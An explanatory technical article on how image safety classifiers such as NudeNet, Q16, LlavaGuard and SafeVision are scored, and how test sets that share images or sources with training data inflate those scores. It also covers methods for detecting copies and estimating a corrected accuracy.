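# Image safety classifiers tested on images from their own training sources: inflated scores, detection and consequences

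## What an image safety classifier does and what its test score assumes

An image safety classifier is a model that labels a picture safe or unsafe, sometimes with a category of harm such as sexual content, violence or hate. Websites run these classifiers on the pictures users upload, and image generator companies run them on the output before customers see it. Researchers use them to tag collections of web images too large to check by hand. To measure how well a classifier works, developers usually divide a labelled dataset in two, train on one part and count the mistakes on the other. This division is called the split, and the mistake count becomes the score that papers and product pages report.

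The score can be too high when the training and test images come from the same source, such as a website, search query, video, uploader, image generator or earlier dataset. The classifier may then do well by recognising a picture it was trained on, or a logo that appears on every picture from one website, and do worse on pictures from other sources. Researchers call this leakage, because information about the test images reached the model during training.

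### Three common designs

NudeNet, an open-source nudity classifier, is an ordinary image network trained on labelled pictures. It takes an image's pixel values and outputs one probability for "safe" and one for "unsafe", as PyPI's *NudeNet* page documents. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the correct label and adjusts every weight in the network to reduce the error. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of eight image safety classifiers, describes NudeNet as trained from scratch, meaning that its developers did not start from a network already trained on other pictures. The paper puts its training set at roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images, though the download page gives that figure for a companion tool that locates body parts.

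Many other small classifiers build on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. A developer can leave CLIP as it is and train only a small classifier that takes the embedding as input. NSFW_Detector (NSFW stands for "not safe for work") works this way and comes from LAION, the organisation behind some of the largest public collections of web images. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) describes it as a three-layer network on top of CLIP that outputs a number between 0 and 1. In that audit, an image that scores above 0.7 counts as unsafe.

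Q16 also uses CLIP, but trains even less. CLIP gives embeddings to both sentences and pictures, and places a sentence close to the pictures it describes. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) began with one sentence for acceptable images and one for inappropriate ones. They then adjusted only the embeddings of those two sentences until they best separated the training pictures. Q16 labels a new picture according to which of the two learned embeddings is closer to the picture's own, measured by cosine similarity. The training set consisted of 962 pictures that raters had judged morally bad and 712 that they had judged good, all from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID). About 60 training images were enough to take accuracy above 90%.

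A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, so an operator can write the rules into the prompt. Some operators prompt a general-purpose VLM without fine-tuning it. Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, fine-tuned one to take a picture and a written policy and return a rating, a category and a reason. To train the model to follow the policy, they took pictures labelled "unsafe", edited the policy to permit the category in question, and changed the label to "safe". *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lets operators add a new category of harm through the prompt, whereas a classifier with fixed categories would need retraining. Newer compact models such as the one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) also accept custom policies. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes applying the rules of the social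 network Bluesky with a model called Shieldstral. The model receives the full policy ten times, each time with a question about one harm label. If every score is below 0.5, the post counts as safe. Otherwise it gets the label with the highest score.

When a classifier follows a written policy, the correct label depends on both the policy and the image. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled one set of images under five policies, and the share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% to 59%. They also found that VLMs fine-tuned under a single policy overfit to it and do poorly under others. A test score therefore applies only to the policy and the kind of image used in the test.

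### What the metrics count

A classifier can miss an unsafe picture or flag a safe one. Recall is the share of unsafe pictures that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of safe pictures that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are unsafe. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

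Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) tested an early version of their filter for sexual images in *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced LAION's collection of 5.85 billion captioned images. The test used 1,000 images from each of five categories, three of which count as unsafe. The filter caught 96.45% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 7.96% of the safe ones. The upper row of the table shows those rates as approximate counts. The lower row shows a hypothetical case with the same rates and the same 3,000 unsafe images, but with enough safe images added that only 3% of the total is unsafe.

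| Images | Unsafe, flagged | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged | Safe, passed | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 unsafe, 2,000 safe | 2,894 | 106 | 159 | 1,841 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 3,000 unsafe, 97,000 safe | 2,894 | 106 | 7,721 | 89,279 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The classifier is the same in both rows, but nearly three in four of its flags are wrong in the lower one. Precision and F1 depend on the mix of safe and unsafe images, so both will be higher on a test set with many unsafe images than when the classifier is used on mostly harmless ones.

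Recall and the false positive rate depend on which pictures are tested, but not on the share that are unsafe. In the lower row, the filter flags more than 10% of all pictures. LAION released a later version, built on CLIP, that tagged only 3% of LAION-5B, so its false positive rate there must have been well under 8%. Either the later version was better or the safe test images were harder than most. When Leu and colleagues ran that version on harmless pictures, it wrongly flagged one of 11,685 pictures without people and 7.5% of a set of web photographs of people.

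F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier mostly misses harmful images or mostly flags safe ones. On hateful images, Qu and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.533 for Q16 and 0.423 for GPT-4V, an OpenAI VLM. GPT-4V missed fewer of the hateful images, 14% compared with 31% for Q16, but its F1 was lower because it flagged 43% of the safe images, compared with 17% for Q16. A platform that worries most about missing hateful images might well prefer GPT-4V despite its lower F1.

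### What a random split measures

Qu and colleagues also trained their own classifiers. They split their dataset at random, as is usual, with 80% of the images for training and 20% for testing. Because the split is random, the test set has roughly the same websites, search terms and share of unsafe images as the whole dataset. If P is the process that produced the dataset and Q is the stream of images that a platform receives, the test score estimates the classifier's average result under P, meaning on further images gathered in the same way. It estimates the result on other images, including those from Q, only to the extent that they resemble the dataset.

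Qu and colleagues accordingly call their test part "in-distribution". It is a home test set, meaning the test part of the dataset the classifier was trained on. An outside test set comes from sources that are not in the classifier's safety training data. The choice of test set can matter more than the choice of model. In *SingGuard* (2026), one VLM classifier has an F1 of 1.00 on a violence benchmark and 0.61 on UnsafeBench.

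Cross-validation has the same limit as a single random split. Schramowski and colleagues tested Q16 with ten-fold cross-validation. They split SMID into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The average F1 was 0.97. Averaging over ten rounds makes the score depend less on any one split, but every test image still comes from SMID. When the same researchers ran Q16 on ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, it flagged 40,501 images, including 554 of ticks and 397 of spiders. We can't infer from the 0.97 how many of those flags were correct, and the researchers advise dataset creators to check the flagged images by hand.

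A random split also treats images as independent of each other, which web images rarely are. They come in groups, such as reposts of one picture, frames of one video or galleries from one site, and assigning images one by one puts images from the same group in both the training and test sets.

### Copies, near-copies and shared sources

The resulting overlap takes three forms. The first is an exact copy, where the same image is in both the training and test data. Suppose two news sites publish the same photograph of a stabbing and a collector downloads it from each. If one file goes into the training data and the other into the test data, the classifier is tested on an image whose label it was trained on.

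A near-copy is a cropped, resized or edited version of an image, or another shot of the same scene. Two frames taken a second apart in a video of a street fight are near-copies. They show the same people and street in the same light, but almost every pixel value differs, so a search for identical files would not find them.

In shared-source overlap, the training and test pictures show different scenes but come from the same sources. Suppose all the gore in a dataset comes from a forum that stamps its logo in the corner of each picture, and all the safe images come from a stock photo agency. A test picture may show an accident that appears nowhere in the training data and still carry the logo.

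When a test contains copies or near-copies of training images, a classifier can score well by memorising their labels. In the forum example, it can instead learn that the logo means "unsafe", a rule that also works on pictures that were never in the training data. The logo is a source cue, meaning a feature that reveals an image's source and predicts the label only because of how the dataset was assembled. Removing every repeated image would not remove the logo from the remaining ones.

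Memorising and source cues also lead to different mistakes. Memorising raises the score only on test images that have a copy in the training data, and doesn't change how well the classifier does on other images. Relying on a source cue raises the score on all images from that source and causes errors elsewhere. For example, the classifier flags a harmless picture with the forum's logo and may miss gore without it.

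A shared source gives a classifier a useful cue only if the source also predicts the label. Qu and colleagues took their images from LAION-5B and from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. The embeddings of the two groups are separate, so a classifier could easily learn to tell them apart. But this would help it little in predicting safety, since 36% of the LAION images and 44% of the Lexica images are unsafe. Source is a stronger cue in the training data for LAION's own filter. Schuhmann and colleagues added pictures from WikiArt, an online art collection, only as safe examples, so any feature typical of those pictures predicts "safe" in that dataset. Only a test can show whether the filter learned such a feature.

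A classifier's design probably limits how well it can memorise images more than it limits its use of source cues. NudeNet's training could adjust a whole network, which has ample capacity to store individual pictures. Q16 learned only two embeddings, which can store little, but they can still pick up a logo or a visual style if CLIP's embedding encodes it. A VLM that an operator only prompts has no safety training images and therefore no home test set. Information about the test images can still leak in if the operator tries several prompts and reports the best. On UnsafeBench, GPT-4V's overall F1 was 0.61 when the prompt merely asked for "safe" or "unsafe", and 0.68 and 0.71 with two prompts that included definitions. Qu and colleagues took a majority vote across the three prompts.

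### When the home score is the right number

A home score is the right measure when the classifier will be used on the same collection or stream of images that the home test set fairly samples. LAION's filter is a clear case because it was meant to tag the images in LAION's own collection. Schuhmann and colleagues enlarged the training set with similarity search, which quickly finds more examples of a rare kind of picture, but they chose the test images to represent the whole collection and labelled them all by hand.

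Some of those test images may well have copies in the training data. So do other images in LAION, at about the same rate if the test set is a fair sample, and the filter has to tag those too. Removing the copied images from the test would therefore make the score a worse guide to how the filter performs on LAION. Even a source cue helps here, as long as most of the source's pictures in the collection deserve the label, though the filter will keep mislabeling the ones that don't. The test with 1,000 images per category is less suitable because it doesn't match LAION's proportions. Its precision and F1 would not carry over to the collection, though its recall and false positive rate might.

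If a platform trains and tests a classifier on a random sample of its own uploads, the test score should roughly indicate how well the classifier will work on later uploads, at least until the uploads change. But anyone who downloads LAION's filter and runs it on images from outside LAION needs a score measured on the images they mean to filter.

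## Tracing where the training and test images came from

An evaluator can learn a lot about what the training and test images have in common by building a provenance table before running the classifier or looking at any images. The table records where each group of images came from and how the developers selected, labelled and split them. Most of the entries come from the dataset's paper and download page. If the developers also released a list of web addresses, the evaluator can fill in the table website by website.

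Each row covers images with the same history, so a dataset drawn from two websites needs at least two rows. The source column should be as specific as the records allow. "The internet" is too vague, and even "LAION-5B" covers pictures from a huge number of websites. The search query matters because one query tends to return similar pictures. Dates matter because pictures from the same week may show the same event, and because a collection can't contain images made after its release. For AI-generated images, the table also names the generator, because a generator may give its pictures a recognisable look.

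The other columns cover what the developers did with the images. The counts of safe and unsafe images in each row show whether an image's source predicts its label. The annotators column names the people or models that chose the labels, and the filters column lists any program that removed images. The split column gives the size of each part of the dataset and the rule for assigning images to it.

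The table below covers three datasets: UnsafeBench, the LlavaGuard dataset and VISIONHARM-T, which Xu and colleagues built to train SafeVision.

| Images | Source | Search query | Date | Generator | Label | Annotators | Automatic filters | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, real-world | LAION-5B | 158 keywords | 2022 or earlier | not given | 3,228 safe, 1,832 unsafe | three authors of the paper | duplicate removal | random, 80% training, 20% test |
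| UnsafeBench, AI-generated | Lexica | the same 158 keywords | about 2022 to 2024 | mostly Stable Diffusion | 2,870 safe, 2,216 unsafe | the same three authors | duplicate removal | random, 80% training, 20% test |
| LlavaGuard, SMID part | SMID | not given | 2018 or earlier | none (photographs) | counts per source not given | human experts, number not given | none described | 4,571 training, 71 validation, 824 test (both LlavaGuard rows) |
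| LlavaGuard, web part | Google and Bing | not given | 2024 or earlier | not given | counts per source not given | human experts, number not given | none described | as above |
| VISIONHARM-T | LAION-400M | none (models scanned the collection) | 2021 or earlier | not given | 161,209 safe, 372,108 unsafe | models | one image classifier, then four VLMs | 524,875 training, 5,988 validation, 2,454 test |

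The developers describe how they collected their data but do not say when they downloaded it. The table therefore gives limits on those dates, inferred from when each collection or paper appeared and from the spread of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in 2022.

### What the two parts of UnsafeBench share

Qu and colleagues split an OpenAI content policy's definitions of 11 harm categories into keywords. They then had a language model suggest ten specific examples for each category, which brought the total to 158 keywords, or 12 to 16 per category. They searched LAION-5B and Lexica for each keyword and collected the closest matches. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images.

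UnsafeBench excluded another 2,786 images as "not applicable", mainly noise such as blurry pictures or unidentifiable text. That left 10,146 images with a safe or unsafe label. This removed 29% of the Lexica images but only 13% of those from LAION-5B. A platform can't discard unclear uploads this way, so UnsafeBench scores don't cover a kind of image that a classifier will have to process in use.

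Each keyword supplied about 64 of the labelled images on average. Under the random 80/20 split, the chance that all 64 end up in the training set is 0.8^64, less than one in a million, so almost every keyword must have supplied both training and test images.

Smaller sources often end up in both parts too. If a website contributed k images and the split assigns each one independently, the website appears in both parts with probability 1 − 0.8^k − 0.2^k, which is 32% for two images, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Qu and colleagues don't report how many images each website contributed, so the number of shared websites is unknown, but any website that contributed more than a handful is probably in both parts.

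The two parts also share annotators. Two authors labelled every image independently, and a third gave an opinion when they disagreed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is only moderate agreement, so many labels depend on how these particular people defined "unsafe". For example, they judged pictures by content regardless of style, so a painted nude could count as unsafe. In VISIONHARM-C, a second, smaller dataset by Xu and colleagues, art showing an exposed person counts as normal. A classifier that learned the first convention would score lower under the second even if it had never used a source cue.

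A strength of UnsafeBench is that its safe images came from the same searches as its unsafe ones. All 158 keywords were meant to find unsafe pictures, yet 60% of the labelled results were safe. A classifier therefore can't do well just by distinguishing the results of "unsafe" searches from ordinary photographs. Individual keywords may still predict the label, since a search for "swastika" probably returns a larger share of unsafe images than one for "harassment in the workplace". An evaluator would need the label counts for each keyword to check this.

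### LlavaGuard and VISIONHARM-T

Helff and colleagues began with SMID, the set of photographs that also supplied Q16's training data. Most of SMID's harmful pictures show violence or hate, few show self-harm or animal cruelty, and almost none have sexual content. To fill these gaps, the researchers scraped Google and Bing until every category had at least 100 images of varying severity. The sexual images must therefore come almost entirely from the search engines, while many of the violent ones come from SMID. A classifier could use an image's source to help guess its category of harm. The source is probably less useful for telling safe images from unsafe ones, because the researchers looked for images of different severity within each category.

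Each of the dataset's 5,466 entries pairs an image with a policy, and some images appear more than once. Of these entries, 3,242 use the default policy and the rest use an altered one, so the dataset apparently contains no more than 3,242 different images. A random split of the entries could have put the same image in training under one policy and in the test set under another. Helff and colleagues state that no test image appears in training, which rules this out. The two sets may still share websites, searches or photographers, and the researchers don't describe checking for near-copies.

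For VISIONHARM-T, Xu and colleagues used models to select and label the images. They first trained an image classifier on a hand-collected set of unsafe pictures and ran it over LAION-400M, an earlier LAION collection of 400 million captioned images. They then gave four VLMs each picture with the definition of its proposed category, and kept the picture only if all four classified it as belonging to that category.

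The researchers describe this filtering before the split into training, validation and test images, so the filter covered the test images too. Images on which the four VLMs disagreed are therefore missing from the test, although a platform would have to classify such images. The test labels also come from models, so a high score partly reflects agreement with those models. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned one of the four, InternVL2_5-8B, to make the larger version of SafeVision.

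The test is not necessarily easy for the models that filtered it. InternVL2_5-26B also had to approve every picture, yet it later reached only 53% accuracy on the test set. This may be because the model checked each picture against a single category during filtering but had to choose among ten in the test. The test images may also have gone through further selection.

The mix of categories suggests further selection. Sexual images make up 62% of the training set and 61% of the validation set, but only 3.5% of the test set. Pictures of weapons or substance abuse make up 5% of the training set and 47% of the test set. A random draw would not produce such differences. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the test images, so the entry in the split column should be "rule unknown", not "random".

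They also revised the written policy after studying the model's mistakes on the 5,988 validation images, and later trained the model on corrected answers to those mistakes. The validation images therefore count as training data in a check for leakage.

Between rounds of training, the researchers filtered the dataset again with SafeVision as one of four voting models, giving its vote more weight each round. They say they refined "the dataset" but don't say whether that included the test set. If it did, SafeVision's votes affected which images it was tested on, and images that were hard for it to classify were more likely to be removed. An evaluator should ask the developers whether the test set was filtered this way before relying on the home score.

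### When each label has its own source

A provenance table can reveal a more serious problem. In the forum example, all the gore came from one source and all the safe images from another. A random split cannot reveal this, because the source predicts the label equally well in the training and test sets.

The label counts in the table show how far a dataset is from this worst case. Suppose someone sees only the source of each image and always guesses that source's more common label. Their accuracy would be

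A = (1/N) × Σ max(safe images from source s, unsafe images from source s),

where N is the total number of images and the sum runs over all sources. The figure to compare it with is the accuracy of giving every image the dataset's more common label.

For UnsafeBench, with LAION-5B and Lexica as the two sources, A is (3,228 + 2,870) / 10,146, or 60%. Calling every image safe also gives 60%, so knowing the database doesn't help. The result could be different for individual websites. But A can be misleadingly high when sources are narrow, because if a website supplied only one image, its more common label is always that image's label. To avoid this, the evaluator can find each source's more common label in the training part and count how often it is correct in the test part.

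The video set collected for *A Multimodal CNN-based Tool to Censure Inappropriate Video Scenes* (de Freitas, Mendes and colleagues, 2019) is at the other extreme, with 33,500 inappropriate and 33,500 appropriate videos. The inappropriate ones come from XVideos, a pornography website, and from sites that specialise in gore. The appropriate ones come from YouTube-8M, a research collection of YouTube videos, plus 80 recordings of gallbladder surgery from the Cholec80 dataset. Each source supplied only one label, so A is 100%, compared with 50% for giving every video the same label.

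The researchers don't describe reviewing individual videos, so each video's label seems to come from its source alone. Their classifier reached an F1 of about 0.99 on the 10% of the data used for testing. It may have learned to recognise pornography and gore, which look different from most of YouTube. It may also have relied on logos, video quality or typical soundtracks, since it takes both images and audio as input. Readers can't tell from the score how much each contributed.

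The surgery videos show blood and organs but are labelled appropriate, so they at least address the obvious shortcut of flagging any video that shows these things. But a 10% test split would contain only about eight of them among roughly 3,000 appropriate videos, so flagging all eight would have raised the classifier's false positive rate by less than 0.3 percentage points. The recordings also show only one type of operation, performed by 13 surgeons, so a classifier could learn to accept such footage and still flag other medical videos.

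The P2 dataset is a less extreme case. He, Wilson and colleagues (2024) assembled it for *Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers*, a comparison of models for detecting pornography. According to the paper's description of the data, most of the pornographic images come from Reddit and most of the clean ones from ImageNet. The abstract lists Google Open Images instead of ImageNet, so the table should record both until the researchers resolve the discrepancy. They also took images from an older public dataset, P2datasetFull. It contains both pornographic and clean pictures, which weakens the link between source and label, but the researchers don't say how many images they took from it.

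Some of their choices remove possible shortcuts. They picked clean images that show people, so a classifier can't treat any person as a sign of pornography. They resized every picture to 256 × 256 pixels, which removes differences in file dimensions. But differences in lighting, compression or framing between the Reddit and ImageNet images could remain.

One version of P2 has a third class, "porn-indicative", for suggestive pictures without obvious exposure of sexual organs. These also come mostly from Reddit, so the source is little help in telling them from pornography. A classifier that relied on the source could still get a high overall score. If every clean image came from ImageNet and everything else from Reddit, a classifier that called all ImageNet pictures clean and all Reddit pictures pornographic would be right on 5,688 of the 6,138 test images, or 93%, while missing every porn-indicative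 one. Its real accuracy would probably be lower because of the images from P2datasetFull, but an evaluator should look at the results for each class before trusting the overall accuracy.

This way of collecting images is understandable, since pornography sites have plenty of pornographic images and ordinary photo collections have few. According to He and colleagues, another dataset, LSPD, was collected the same way, with pornographic images taken mainly from adult websites and the others from Google searches for 250 categories of keywords.

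Traces of image editing can also reveal the label. Piao and colleagues built a benchmark called SafeEditBench by using Google's Nano Banana model to edit the harmful part out of unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. The two pictures in each pair show nearly the same scene, so a classifier can no longer infer the label from the background or composition. But only the safe picture has been edited. If editing leaves detectable traces, a classifier trained on such pairs could learn that the traces mean "safe". Piao and colleagues trained one of their models on edited data of this kind, so the concern applies most directly to that model. The benchmark's five policies assign different labels to the same pictures, which limits the shortcut somewhat.

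### When datasets with different names overlap

An evaluator may also want to know whether a classifier was trained on images from a test set whose name differs from that of the training set. To find out, the evaluator needs to make a table of each dataset's image sources and look for sources that appear in both tables.

Q16 and LlavaGuard share a source, the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), which Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018) created for research in moral psychology. It contains 2,941 freely available photographs and more than 820,000 judgments from 2,716 participants. Q16's developers left out the pictures with middling moral ratings and trained on the other 1,674, or 57% of the set. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that Q16 was therefore trained on part of their test set, and that this may explain some of its accuracy there.

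The size of that part is unclear because Helff and colleagues don't report how many of the test images come from SMID. If those images were a random sample of SMID, more than half would have been in Q16's training data. The benefit to Q16 is also uncertain. Q16 was trained to predict whether people found a picture morally good or bad, while LlavaGuard's annotators judged whether it broke a safety policy. A memorized label would help only when the two judgments agree, which Helff and colleagues expect to happen often but not always.

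Qu and colleagues also tested their own classifiers on SMID. It is an outside test set for those classifiers, which were trained on UnsafeBench, but not for Q16. They report using 2,941 SMID images, although the rating limits they describe left Schramowski and colleagues with 1,674. An evaluator who wants to reproduce the result would need to ask which images they used.

Datasets built from earlier ones inherit their sources. The unsafe pictures in SafeEditBench come from LlavaGuard's test set, and Piao and colleagues trained part of their system on LlavaGuard's training set. The two sets contain different images, according to Helff and colleagues, but both draw on SMID, Google and Bing. Piao and colleagues also trained their full system on about 100,000 other pictures, which they describe only as "internet-sourced". Those pictures could include copies of LlavaGuard's test images, some of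 which also came from the internet.

One collection can also appear under two names. Qu and colleagues tested on a "Violent Behavior" dataset and Xu and colleagues on a "Weapon" dataset, but both papers link to the same page on Roboflow, a website that hosts image datasets. Both teams also used the same Roboflow collection of 544 images of hanging. Because of this overlap, good results in both papers would not independently confirm that classifiers work on new sources. The overlap is not leakage, since neither team reports training on these images.

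The LAION collections also link several training and test sets. Qu and colleagues report that NSFW_Detector was trained on a subset of LAION-400M, which is also the source of VISIONHARM-T. The real-world images in UnsafeBench come from the later LAION-5B. This matters for published comparisons because Qu and colleagues tested NSFW_Detector on UnsafeBench, and Xu and colleagues trained SafeVision on VISIONHARM-T and then tested it on UnsafeBench. The real-world images, which make up half of UnsafeBench, may therefore share websites, or even pictures, with the training data of both classifiers.

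Some of this overlap is impossible for the other half. LAION-400M came out in 2021, before people began filling Lexica with Stable Diffusion images, so it can't contain them.

Knowing that two datasets came from the same source isn't enough to tell how many images they share, and if the source is very large, the number may be small. Suppose LAION-400M contains 12 million sexual images, or 3% of the total, which is the share that LAION's filter tagged in LAION-5B. Suppose also that NSFW_Detector's developers trained it on 100,000 of them, chosen at random. Each of the 86 sexual images in VISIONHARM-T's test part would then have about a 0.8% chance of being in the training data, and the expected number of shared images would be 0.7. SMID is so much smaller that two halves of it, each drawn independently at random, would share about 735 images.

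The true number for LAION could be well above this estimate. Neither team chose images at random, and both may have favoured the most blatant examples. Reposts can also leave several copies of a popular picture in one collection. An evaluator has to compare the images directly to get the actual number.

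## Finding copied images and estimating their effect on the score

A search for copies compares the test images with the training images and lists the pairs that show the same picture or scene. Evaluators usually move from fast, strict methods to slow, tolerant ones. They compare file hashes first, then perceptual hashes, then nearest neighbours in embedding space, and finally a person looks at the candidate pairs. After counting the copies, they can estimate how much the copies changed the score.

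### File hashes

A file hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's bytes. Identical files get the same hash and different files practically never do, so a computer can quickly check large collections for exact copies. But changing a single byte produces a completely different hash. If a website strips the camera details from a photograph or saves it again at lower quality, the new file looks the same to a person, but its hash no longer matches the original's.

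Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file itself catches copies that differ only in their metadata, though it still misses resized and recompressed ones. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets of malicious programs drawn as grey or coloured images. In one of them, MalNet-Tiny, 14.9% of the test images matched a training image pixel for pixel, even though the developers had already removed programs with identical file hashes. Two app files can differ in a signing certificate, for example, and still produce the same picture.

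File hashes also can't link different edits of one photograph. Buljić and Muminović (2026), in *Only Means Only*, found many such edits in iHarmony4, a benchmark for image harmonisation. Harmonisation means adjusting the colours of an object pasted into a photograph to match its surroundings. The benchmark's developers recoloured an object in real photographs, sometimes producing several images from one photograph, and a model has to restore the original colours. The developers had promised that no photograph would appear in both the training and test sets, but 1,822 of the 7,404 test images (24.6%) share a photograph with the training set. Each recoloured image is a different file with a different name, so checks for repeated names or bytes miss the overlap. Buljić and Muminović found it because each file name includes an identifier for the original photograph.

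Collections of unsafe images can also contain near-duplicates. A meme dataset may include one photograph with twenty different captions, and the two images in each SafeEditBench pair are nearly identical outside the edited area. If the developers kept upload numbers or original file names, an evaluator should compare those before comparing pixels.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a code computed from what a picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar codes. One common type, dHash, shrinks the picture to a grey version nine pixels wide and eight high, then records whether each pixel is brighter than the one next to it, which gives 64 ones and zeros. Another type, pHash, records the broad patterns of light and dark. To compare two pictures, a program counts the positions where their codes differ, called the Hamming distance. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes few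 or no positions, but mirroring, rotating or heavily cropping it can change many.

The evaluator has to choose the largest distance that counts as a match. Larson and Leach allowed up to 4 of the 64 positions to differ. In the MaleVis dataset, 38.3% of the test images had a match in the training set at distance 0, and 50.6% had one at distance 4 or less. To check that the looser limit wasn't pairing unrelated images, they counted how often matched images had different labels. On five of seven datasets, labels differed in at most 0.15% of matched pairs, compared with 50–99% of random pairs.

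That check is much less useful for a safety dataset because it has only two labels. With UnsafeBench's mix of 60% safe and 40% unsafe images, two random images would have the same label 52% of the time. Looking at a sample of pairs at each distance is more informative.

Buljić and Muminović ran dHash on the photographs in iHarmony4 to look for copies with unrelated names. At distance 0 they confirmed four more pairs. Three were the same picture saved again, and one showed the same scene. Allowing a distance of 4 gave 8 candidates, and allowing a distance of 8 gave 78. They did not review the extra candidates, so nobody knows how many are real copies.

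### Nearest neighbours in embedding space

Embeddings can reveal copies that have changed too much for a perceptual hash to match. The evaluator computes an embedding for every image and, for each test image, finds the training images with the most similar embeddings. Similarity is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) used CLIP embeddings to search for copies within and between seven widely used image datasets. They counted a pair as identical if its cosine similarity was at least 0.98, and as near-identical if it was between 0.95 and 0.98. They found copies or near-copies in every dataset. In the worst case, about 10.7% of the test images from OpenImages had a match in LAION-400M.

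They also tested the thresholds on 5,000 photographs from a collection of 31,783. They altered the photographs by, for example, cropping, mirroring, rotating, blurring, shrinking and recolouring them, then searched the collection for the originals. Both thresholds caught all the unaltered photographs and produced almost no false matches. But the 0.98 threshold caught only 8% of the altered copies, and the 0.95 threshold caught only 16%.

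A split may therefore still contain copies even if a search at these thresholds finds none. An evaluator also can't divide the number of altered copies found by 0.16 to get the true number, because some of the alterations in the test, such as inverting the colours or rotating by 45 degrees, were harsher than most reposted pictures undergo. The test also didn't include second shots of the same scene, which may be harder to find than a resized picture.

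The low catch rate comes mainly from the strict thresholds. CLIP usually ranked the original first for cropped, mirrored or resized versions. An evaluator can therefore find more copies by pairing each test image with its closest training image, sorting the pairs by similarity and reviewing them from the top without a fixed cut-off, though this means spending more time looking at images.

Even a tiny false positive rate can produce many false matches in a large search, because it applies to each pair of images. Ramos and colleagues measured a rate of at most 2.08 in ten million at the 0.95 threshold. VISIONHARM-T has 2,454 test images and 524,875 training images, which makes about 1.3 billion pairs, so the same rate would produce up to 268 false matches. The number could be higher if pornographic pictures resemble each other more than the everyday photographs in the experiment did.

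Researchers disagree about which embeddings to use. Ramos and colleagues preferred CLIP to DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions, because DINOv2 did worse on cropped and rotated pictures. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, tried CLIP first, found the results unsatisfactory without explaining why, and switched to DINOv2. If the dataset is small enough, an evaluator can run both and review the candidates from each.

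### Human review

Automatic searches can return far more candidates than real copies. *Reversible Column Networks* (2022), a paper on image recognition models, describes a search through a huge set of web pictures for copies of ImageNet's test images. The search returned more than 10,000 candidates, of which about 1,200 were copies or near-copies.

*Do we train on test data?* (Barz and Denzler, 2019) describes a review procedure that others could reuse, applied to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny object photographs. Barz and Denzler found the closest training image for each test image, then sorted the pairs by distance. One person went through the sorted pairs, viewing each with an image of the pixel differences, and classified it as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate, very similar or different. The reviewer stopped after 20 "different" pairs in a row.

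Reviewed pairs can also help set a threshold for later searches. *Deep Learning Benchmarks and Datasets for Social Media Image Classification* (2020), a study of disaster photographs, identified 5,593 copies and near-copies in its test sets. It used the distances between the confirmed pairs to choose an approximate threshold for automatic detection.

Reviewers need a written definition of a near-copy, because the count depends heavily on it. Barz and Denzler report duplicates for 3.3% of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, but that includes 39 images whose duplicates are in the test set itself. Only 286, or 2.9%, have a duplicate in the training set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, put that share at about 8%. They inspected the ten closest training images under each of two similarity measures, while Barz and Denzler inspected only the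 closest one. Recht and colleagues also counted any pair that showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colours or position differed.

ImageNet shows the same pattern. Most researchers use its 50,000 validation images as the test set. Ramos and colleagues found 789 exact copies among them and Kisel and colleagues found 797, but their counts of near-copies differed much more, at 891 and 269.

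For a safety dataset, the reviewer should also record the labels of both images, because copies don't always have the same label. Sometimes one label is wrong, but both may be correct if two memes use the same photograph with different captions, one hateful and the other harmless.

### From a count of copies to a corrected score

Let p be the share of test images with a copy or near-copy in the training set. "Copy accuracy" is the classifier's accuracy on those images, and "clean accuracy" is its accuracy on the rest. Then

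observed accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × copy accuracy.

An evaluator who can run the classifier should measure both accuracies directly. With only a published score and an estimate of p, the evaluator can solve for the clean accuracy:

clean accuracy = (observed accuracy − p × copy accuracy) / (1 − p).

Setting copy accuracy to 100% gives the lowest possible clean accuracy. Recht and colleagues did this for a typical CIFAR-10 model with an observed accuracy of 93%, where 8% of the test images had copies in the training set. The clean accuracy is then (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92, or 92.4%, so the copies added at most 0.6 percentage points. Models of this kind scored 8 to 9 points lower on a new test set that they collected to resemble the original, so copies explain only a small part of that drop.

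The result doesn't change much if the search missed some copies. If the true share were 16%, the clean accuracy would be 91.7%.

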